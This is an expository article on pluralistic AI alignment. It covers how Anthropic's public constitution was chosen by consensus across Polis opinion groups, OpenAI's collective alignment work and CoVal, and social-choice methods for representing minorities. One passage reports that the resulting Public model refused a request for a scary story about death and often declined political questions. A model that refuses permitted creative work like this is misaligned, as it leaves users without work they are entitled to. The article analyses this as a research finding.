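Polis's usual method divided the participants into two groups. The organisers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates.

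The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the public's ranking until they had the same number, so that the two documents would be similar enough for a fair comparison. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it, or if one group is unanimous and about 72% of the other agrees. Because the cut-off wasn't based on how much agreement a principle should need, the public would have had to agree more strongly for a principle to count if Anthropic's document had contained fewer ideas.

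Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that they left out because the groups disagreed:

- The AI should put the common good ahead of what individuals want or have a right to.
- The AI should put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of the welfare of the group.

They call these "conflicting public statements", but both are from the organisers' own opening list. The organisers had marked eight of their opening statements as potentially controversial, and none of the eight is in the constitution. The other six include protecting free speech even when content is harmful, prioritising marginalised communities, and supporting democracy. (One principle does discourage conspiracy theories, as one of the eight did, but in different words.)

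Grouping participants differently could have changed which statements passed. In an invented example, 86% of participants want a chatbot to recommend outside sources, and 86% want it to be informal. The two opinion groups are the same size, and so are the two age groups.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Score | Under 45 | 45 and over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend outside sources | 100% | 72% | 0.72 | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
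| Be informal | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 100% | 72% | 0.72 |

With the opinion groups, only informality passes the cut-off of 0.723. With the age groups, only outside sources do.

However, no regrouping could have got a truly contested statement past that cut-off, because dividing people into groups can't raise a statement's score above its overall agreement rate. A statement with 60% support scores at most 0.60 however people are grouped. The choice of groups mattered for statements near the cut-off, but the near-consensus requirement excluded everything further below it.

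The two groups may also not have been very distinct. On the paper's polarisation index, where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. Polis never reports fewer than two groups, and Huang and colleagues don't give a silhouette score, which would measure how well separated the groups were. Participants cast at most 14% of the possible votes on the remaining statements, so the software had to fill in the rest. The data are public, so a researcher could check how many principles would change with three or four groups.

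### How the trained models compared

The organisers trained a Public model with the new constitution and a Standard model with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. By the organisers' count, the two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

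The models were about equally capable. The Public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and the Standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful but rated the Standard model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference just statistically significant, but Anthropic reports no significant difference in its blog post.

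The clearest result came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small", though it was especially large for disability, possibly because of the principle about accessibility.

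The organisers also used OpinionQA to compare the models' answers with those of Americans ranging from very liberal to very conservative. Both models were closer to liberals. But the Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the Standard model for every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and a model that avoids political arguments scores lower on OpinionQA. People don't always want a chatbot to say what they would say themselves, so the lower score doesn't mean that the Public model represents their wishes less well.

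These tests use groups defined by researchers, whereas the organisers used computed groups to select the constitution. The tests are more independent as a result, because they don't evaluate the model with the same votes that shaped the constitution. The BBQ result is also reassuring about the process, which ignored demographics when selecting principles but still produced a model with less demographic bias.

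But the tests can't show whether the two opinion groups feel represented, because nobody asked their members to rate the models. They also can't show that grouping participants helped. The Public model differs from the Standard model in its whole constitution, so the lower bias could come from a few principles that would have been selected without the groups. To find out, someone would need to train a third model on the 95 ideas with the highest overall agreement. Since participants agreed on so much, that list might be nearly identical to the one used.

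The organisers didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

Both were research models. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its deployed models. One principle from a list of 75 is a modest result, though about half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution.

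### OpenAI's search for shared preferences

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

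OpenAI focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and didn't divide participants into opinion groups, so a view could have an effect only if enough of all the participants held it. An average agreement of 80% with the Model Spec can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If three-quarters of participants agreed with it 90% of the time and the rest agreed only 50% of the time, as they would by chance when choosing between two answers, the average would still be 80%.

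A researcher or a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

This input has a more direct route to deployed models than the 2023 constitution did. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and says the company is still investing in collective alignment. But the 2025 report doesn't test whether the changes affected any model's behavior.

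In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a dataset from the same participants that makes the disagreements easier to see. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants to give criteria for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, and to rate how much they cared about each one from −10 to 10. One version, CoVal-full, keeps about 15,000 criteria, even when they conflict. The other, CoVal-core, keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers say it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

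One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one criterion is to include the Islamic context and another is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. Neither is in the shorter list, CoVal-core, where the criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Someone who read only CoVal-core wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

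The full version's scoring rule is a compromise between counting people and counting views. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For the same average rating, a criterion rated by 16 people therefore scores twice as high as one rated by a single person, rather than 16 times as high.

In a follow-up study, CoVal's scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs of answers, but individual choices only a little over 60% of the time. The two versions ordered 90% of pairs the same way, so dropping the conflicting criteria hardly affected the scores. That may be partly because the test answers were the crowd's favourites and rewritten versions of them. The study therefore provides little evidence about answers that only a minority would like.

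### Global dialogues and community constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project has since held six rounds of Global Dialogues with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, according to *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025. The organisers use stratified sampling, which fixes some groups in advance, and "bridging-based" methods to find agreement. The review doesn't explain which groups a statement has to bridge. It reports that preferences differed by region, culture and experience, and gives this as a reason to avoid one set of rules for everyone.

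A separate project on political bias used preset groups. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging whether a chatbot is biased, with "over 70% consensus across political groups". Agreement between liberals and conservatives is easier to understand than agreement between "group A" and "group B". But the figure could mean 70% of all participants or at least 70% of each group, and only the second would rule out widespread opposition from one side.

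The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and government AI safety institutes have used the Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also says that tests on its evaluation platform, Weval, influenced how developers adjusted and released models in 2025. It doesn't name any model that changed or say how, so this claim is hard to assess.

Newer Polis consultations collect more votes per person, but that doesn't necessarily make the groups more reliable. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, a slide deck by Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports 87,317 votes from a sample of over 1,000 Americans that, unlike the one in 2023, was also balanced by race. Participants cast an average of 77 votes each, about twice as many as in 2023. But they had around 1,150 statements to vote on, so the average participant voted on only about 7% of them,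 compared with up to 14% in 2023.

Another approach is to write a constitution for each community. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how Sri Lankan technology journalists, Nigerian influencers and a group of formerly incarcerated people used Polis to write their own constitutions, again selecting principles by agreement across opinion groups. The model checks each draft answer against the community's constitution and revises the draft before replying.

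The formerly incarcerated people wanted the chatbot to recommend talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer. A national sample would probably not propose this principle, and people with no experience of parole might pass on it, which would lower its score. In this case, the decision to treat formerly incarcerated people as a separate public mattered more than how the software grouped them.

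All three communities got a working chatbot, but the people who wrote the constitutions often didn't use it much. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that collective rules are more useful for systems that people can't adjust for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage system.

### Does selecting for consensus defeat the purpose?

Pluralistic alignment is meant to preserve disagreement, but most of these projects look for agreement and discard the rest. For the 2023 constitution, for example, the organisers wrote eight statements that they expected to be controversial, and none of them made it into the final text. The text does include principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which hardly anyone could oppose and which gives a model little guidance.

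The usual reply is that a single rulebook needs common ground. A model can't put both the common good and individual liberty first, and a constitution that included both priorities would train it in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues add that people are less likely to reject rules that every group supports. This is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone, especially when users can't choose a different system.

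People can also agree on how a chatbot should handle disagreement. Under the public constitution, the model should give balanced information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and acknowledge that a question may have more than one correct answer. A model that followed these principles well would give the kind of answer Overton pluralism requires. So a model can follow principles people agree on and still present opinions they disagree on.

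However, it isn't clear that the Public model worked this way. On OpinionQA it tended to decline political questions, and the organisers didn't test how many viewpoints its longer answers covered. A model can be impartial by declining to answer or by presenting every side, and participants never voted on which they preferred.

Leaving a dispute out of the constitution also doesn't settle it, because the model still has to give some answer when a user's freedom conflicts with other people's welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs "up to the model". In practice, the public loses its say on the questions where its members disagree, and the answers depend instead on the training data and the people who chose it.

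Even a principle that people agree on can cause disputes once a model applies it. One principle in the constitution is to choose the "least scary" response. When the organisers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model wrote one. Participants may have been thinking of threats or alarming advice when they voted, and nobody asked them about horror stories. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly concluded from its community models that it's easy to agree on "be fair" but much harder to say what that means for an AI system's behaviour.

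Some critics have the opposite worry, that minorities have too little power to block a rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Ranking statements by agreement across groups reduces this problem, but only for minorities that the software places in a group of their own. Suppose 1,000 participants are split into two equal groups, and 25 people in each group reject a principle. Each group's agreement rate is 95%, so the principle scores 0.90 and passes easily. If those 50 people had their own group, the score would be close to 0.

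Developers have options besides a single consensus document or a list of contradictions. OpenAI suggests it might eventually offer several defaults that reflect different values. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and giving those with more agreement more weight in training, though contradictory statements would still train the model towards conflicting behaviour. A simpler step would be to publish the disputed statements alongside the constitution, with each group's votes and an explanation of what the model does in those cases. Users could then see which of the model's behaviours the public had agreed on and which the developer had decided.

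## Measuring representation without fixing one set of groups

A minority of 50 people among 1,000 could keep a principle out of a collective constitution only if the software put them in their own group. Any measure that uses one fixed set of groups has this problem. Researchers have developed several ways to avoid it, each with drawbacks.

### Protecting every group above a certain size

Justified representation is a condition from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, that protects groups without anyone having to define them. Suppose n people vote on many statements, and an organiser will publish k of the statements. A group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the k places. Justified representation requires that whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of those people approves of something on the published list.

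In the car-free streets example, suppose the city will publish five statements, so any 20 of the 100 residents deserve a place. All 60 supporters approve of the same five statements. The 20 opponents who want to protect local shops (C1) approve only of statements about shops, and the 20 who object that the city never consulted anyone (C2) approve only of statements about consultation. If the city publishes the five most popular statements, all five come from the supporters. The list fails because it includes nothing that C1 or C2 approves of. It passes if the city replaces two of the five with one statement about shops and one about consultation.

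The organiser can test the list without checking all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100. For each unpublished statement, the organiser counts the people who approve of it and of nothing on the list. If any count reaches 20, the list fails. The count ignores which camp people belong to, so 20 wheelchair users from both camps could have a claim even if nobody had thought of them as a group. If there were only ten wheelchair users, the city would have to publish ten statements before they could have a claim.

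The condition allows lists that are badly out of proportion. The city could publish one statement from the 60 supporters, two from C1 and two from C2, and still meet it. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) therefore also uses a stronger version, extended justified representation. This requires that if a group is large enough for three places and agrees on three statements, at least one member approves of three statements on the list.

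One way to meet the stronger condition is to give less credit for each further statement a person approves of: 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The supporters' first statement adds 60 points, their second 30, their third 20 and their fourth 15, while the first from each of C1 and C2 adds 20. The best list of five therefore has three statements from the supporters and one each from C1 and C2. Grossi contrasts this rule with one that only counts how many people approve of at least one statement. The lopsided list is just as good under that rule, because everyone approves of something on it. Choosing between these rules is similar to choosing between weighted and unweighted coverage.

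A platform can also combine justified representation with another goal. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, the platform picks the list of comments that scores highest on a quality such as civility, choosing only from lists that satisfy justified representation. The restriction matters because civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments written in African-American English.

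### Applying the guarantee to Polis

Most votes on Polis are missing. In data from the Uber consultation, Halpern and colleagues found that participants had voted on only about 5% of the statements on average. They proved that missing votes make justified representation very hard to guarantee if the platform decides in advance which statements to show. For some list lengths, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of voters needed by at least about 2,000. If the platform instead uses earlier votes to decide what to show next, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

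They tested this approach on 13 Polis datasets, choosing lists of 5, 7 and 10 statements from each. Software predicted the missing votes so that the researchers could simulate a complete conversation. They removed statements with more than 60% approval because keeping them would have made the task too easy. Each simulated voter saw 20 statements. In 83% of cases, the adaptive method passed a test that guarantees extended justified representation. Picking the most popular statements passed in 62% of cases, even with access to every vote. A list can fail this test and still provide extended justified representation, so the real failure rates may be lower. Picking the most popular statements seems to have been good enough for most of these conversations.

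Choosing the most popular comments did worse on votes from two Reddit forums with opposing politics, where about a quarter of voters approved of at most one of the top ten. That share fell below 10% when the list was chosen for proportionality.

Whether people notice the difference is a separate question. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. It compared three kinds of summary:

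- **Clustering:** the summary that Polis currently provides, based on its opinion groups.
- **Social choice:** comments selected so that they represent all perspectives.
- **Argumentation:** comments selected so that those within a perspective don't contradict each other.

Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. Their judgments are more direct evidence than a mathematical score. But the trial compared whole summaries, so it doesn't show that the guarantee itself caused the better result. Venkat concludes that the approach needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real consultations.

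*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) describes a method of the third kind, which selects k points of view, each a set of compatible statements. Its version of justified representation requires that if one point of view could fully represent n/k of the n people, at least one of those people is fully represented by a selected point of view.

### Auditing a list that someone else chose

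The same condition can show how well an existing list represents people. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) examined the questions moderators put to experts in 12 sessions of deliberative polls, including Meta's forums on AI. They treated each question participants proposed as a voter and used software to estimate how close in meaning it was to the questions the experts answered. A list failed if at least n/k of these voters were closer to the same unasked question than to any question on the list.

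Half of the moderators' 12 lists failed the test. In the worst case, there were 293 proposed questions and 11 places, so a group of about 27 voters was large enough to deserve a place, but on average about 60 were closer to the same unasked question than to any on the list. Lists written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a passing average score in nine of the 12 sessions, though the moderators' lists beat GPT-4o's average in two. An optimisation program that chose among participants' own questions always passed.

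The program has an advantage because it optimises the measure the audit uses. Its lists still scored well when De and colleagues used different software to measure similarity, which makes the result more credible. But similar wording doesn't guarantee similar concerns, and nobody asked the participants which questions they would have preferred.

### Guarantees over statements nobody has written yet

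Choosing from existing statements leaves out people whose shared view nobody has put into words. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements. To represent n people with k statements, the model first tries to write one that some group of n/k people would all rate as highly as possible. The algorithm assigns that statement to the n/k people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone else until it has k statements.

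Each statement therefore represents the same number of people, which rules out the lopsided list in the streets example. Fish and colleagues call this condition balanced justified representation, and prove that their method satisfies it for every possible statement, as long as the model makes no mistakes.

In their first trial, Fish, Gölz and colleagues reduced the opinions of 100 Americans on personalised chatbots to five statements. Of a new sample of 100, 93 said that one of the statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". For a later version of the paper, they used the method on abortion policy and assigned each of the five statements to a fifth of a new sample of 100 people. This was a harder test because not everyone could be assigned their favourite statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". However, with five statements,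 the guarantee covers only views shared by at least a fifth of the participants.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how real models' mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model's predictions of people's ratings can be off by one point, no algorithm can rule out every case in which a large enough group would rate some other statement up to two points higher.

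Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit, and give each group words in proportion to its size. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the words should go to the majority. Ordinary justified representation would allow a list that gives each side equal space.

The researchers tried this on comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The limit was 164 words, so each person controlled four. They then tested 100 alternative statements, checking whether each would have served a large enough group much better. Such a group existed for 5% of the alternatives with the new method and 37% with a summary based on clusters of similar comments. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers picked the 41 people by hand, the alternatives came from the new method's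 own drafts, and GPT-4o predicted all the ratings.

Grossi has a more basic concern about using language models for this. Outsiders can't practically retrace the computation behind a model's output, so the result is hard to justify to participants. For high-stakes decisions, Grossi would usually prefer a simpler algorithm that does the job even approximately.

### Fair clustering

Some evaluators need groups of people as well as a list of statements. Grossi proposes fair clustering as an alternative to k-means, so that people don't end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

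But fair clustering has more than one definition. In the earlier example with 60 residents at position 0, 36 at 4 and 4 at 10, minimising the largest distance gave the four people at 10 their own group and merged the other 96. Another definition adapts justified representation, and requires that no set of n/k people would all be closer to some other possible centre than to their nearest chosen centre.

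With two groups, n/k is 50, so only a set of at least 50 people can have a claim to a closer centre. The division with the merged group fails because that group's centre is at 1.5, and the 60 people at 0 would all be closer to a centre at 0. The k-means division passes because those 60 people have a centre at their position and the other 40 are too few to have a claim. The rule favours large groups, so it rejects the division that protects the four people. They would have a claim only with at least 25 groups, when n/k would be 4 or less.

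Other fair clustering methods try to give each cluster a similar mix of, say, men and women. That would be a poor choice for an opinion map because it could hide disagreement between the sexes. Whichever kind of fairness an evaluator picks, the result is still a single partition, so coverage scores can change with the number of groups.

### Checking thousands of overlapping groups

An evaluator can check how well a chatbot represents overlapping groups, such as women, people over 65, and women over 65. Kearns and colleagues proposed this kind of audit to catch problems like the one in their classifier, which looked fair by race and by gender but rejected every black woman. They limit the audit to groups that a simple rule can define, and multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that a gap affecting very few people has little effect on the result.

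Multicalibration applies a similar idea to predictions. Suppose software predicts how people will rate a chatbot's answer, as in the automated version of OvertonBench. The predictions are calibrated if people with a predicted rating of 4 give a 4 on average. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within every group that the evaluator checks. If wheelchair users are one of those groups, software that overestimates their ratings can't pass by underestimating everyone else's.

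The number of groups is less of a problem than it seems. With six attributes that have four categories each, an evaluator can define 5⁶ = 15,625 groups, because a group can also include all four categories of an attribute. Suppose the evaluator wants to know what share of each group feels represented, to within 10 percentage points, and wants a 95% chance that every estimate is that accurate. By a standard statistical bound, it is enough to have this many people in each group:

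ln(40 × number of groups) ÷ (2 × 0.1²)

For one group, that is 185 people. For 15,625 groups, it is 668, less than four times as many.

Finding 668 people in each of the smallest groups is hard. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the evaluator would need a total sample of about 13,400. Specifying all six attributes gives 4,096 groups, which would require 2.7 million people if the groups were all the same size. OvertonBench had about 60 people per question. Multicalibration takes even more data, because it divides each group again by predicted rating.

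Checking only pairs of attributes is a compromise that needs a smaller sample. If the 240 groups formed this way are equally large, a sample of about 7,300 is enough. Research on citizens' panels gives some support for looking at combinations. *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* (De Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas, 2025) found that, in general, matching a panel to the population on combinations of two or more features guarantees better decisions for the population than matching it on each feature separately. That result concerns who makes decisions, though, and an audit of an AI system might not benefit in the same way.

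An audit of this kind also misses failures that don't vary with the chosen attributes. If an answer leaves out people who distrust official statistics, and those people are spread evenly across age, gender and the other attributes, every group will look about equally well represented.

### Reporting results under several partitions

An evaluator can turn Wong's advice to repeat an analysis under each plausible partition into a rule for ranking models, where one model ranks above another only if it does better under every partition. In the streets example, answer A had a higher weighted coverage than B under all four ways of grouping people by opinion, but both scored 0 when people were grouped by age. An evaluator who considered all five groupings would therefore leave A and B unranked and report that A does better when people are grouped by opinion.

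On OvertonBench, the rule would leave DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 unranked on the death penalty, because R1's lead depended on clusters that each contained one person. o4-mini would keep its lead on political questions, since it led with both preset and computed groups.

Evaluators can't reasonably require a ranking to hold under every possible partition, because putting just two dissenters in groups of their own can reverse it. They therefore need to decide which partitions are plausible, preferably before they see any scores. The more partitions they include, the more models will end up unranked.

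*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, makes a related proposal for models trained on human preferences. Developers often pool many people's choices between pairs of answers. If half the choices favour each answer, everyone might be undecided, or two equal groups might want opposite things. The paper argues that when groups' preferences conflict, no amount of pooled data can reveal both who is in each group and what each group wants.

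In its simulation, two groups had opposite preferences about five features of an answer. A model trained on the pooled choices learned almost no preference about any of them. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled data but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups, about eight times as high. The paper wants research on pluralistic alignment to disclose four things:

- **Composition:** which subgroups the data contain, and in what proportions.
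- **Results within subgroups:** what the model has learned about each subgroup's preferences, and how uncertain this is.
- **Identification gap:** how much about the subgroups the pooled data leave undetermined.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about the mix of subgroups.

The sensitivity check comes closest to reporting several partitions. It would let readers see, for example, whether a result holds only if the population consists of two equal camps. But someone still has to decide which alternatives to try.

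### What someone still has to choose

Revel and Pénigaud want the design choices behind any description of a collective will to be explicit, so that people can judge and revise them. All the alternatives in this section involve such choices.

| Method | What someone still chooses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | The statements, what counts as approval, and k | Groups smaller than n/k |
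| Generative social choice | The language model, and k or a word limit | Views that the model predicts badly |
| Fair clustering | The number of groups and the kind of fairness | Small groups or large ones, depending on the rule |
| Subgroup audits | The attributes and the smallest group to check | Disagreements unrelated to the attributes |
| Several partitions | The list of partitions | Divisions that none of them contains |

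Still, some of these choices are much smaller than choosing a partition. There are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to divide 100 people into groups, whereas an organiser who uses justified representation has to choose only a whole number, k, once the statements and votes are in. An audit does not even need k, because the evaluator can report the size of the largest group that agrees on a missing statement and approves of nothing on the list, and let readers decide whether that is too large. In the worst session that De and colleagues audited, the size was about 20% of the proposed questions.

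A fixed cut-off for approval is also unnecessary. De and colleagues use a version that checks every possible cut-off, but it has to assume that ratings are comparable between people, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's.

The choice of statements is harder to avoid. Suppose the city publishes four statements, so that any 25 people who approve of the same statement deserve a place, and all four come from supporters. If all 40 opponents approve of an unpublished statement, "Keep every street open to cars", the list fails. If a moderator has removed that statement, the opponents have only their separate statements about shops and consultation, with 20 approvals each, and the list passes even though 40 people approve of nothing on it. Merging or splitting statements can therefore change the result, much as merging or splitting groups changes coverage. On a platform like Polis, however,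 any opponent could resubmit the missing statement, whereas none of them can move the boundary of an opinion group.
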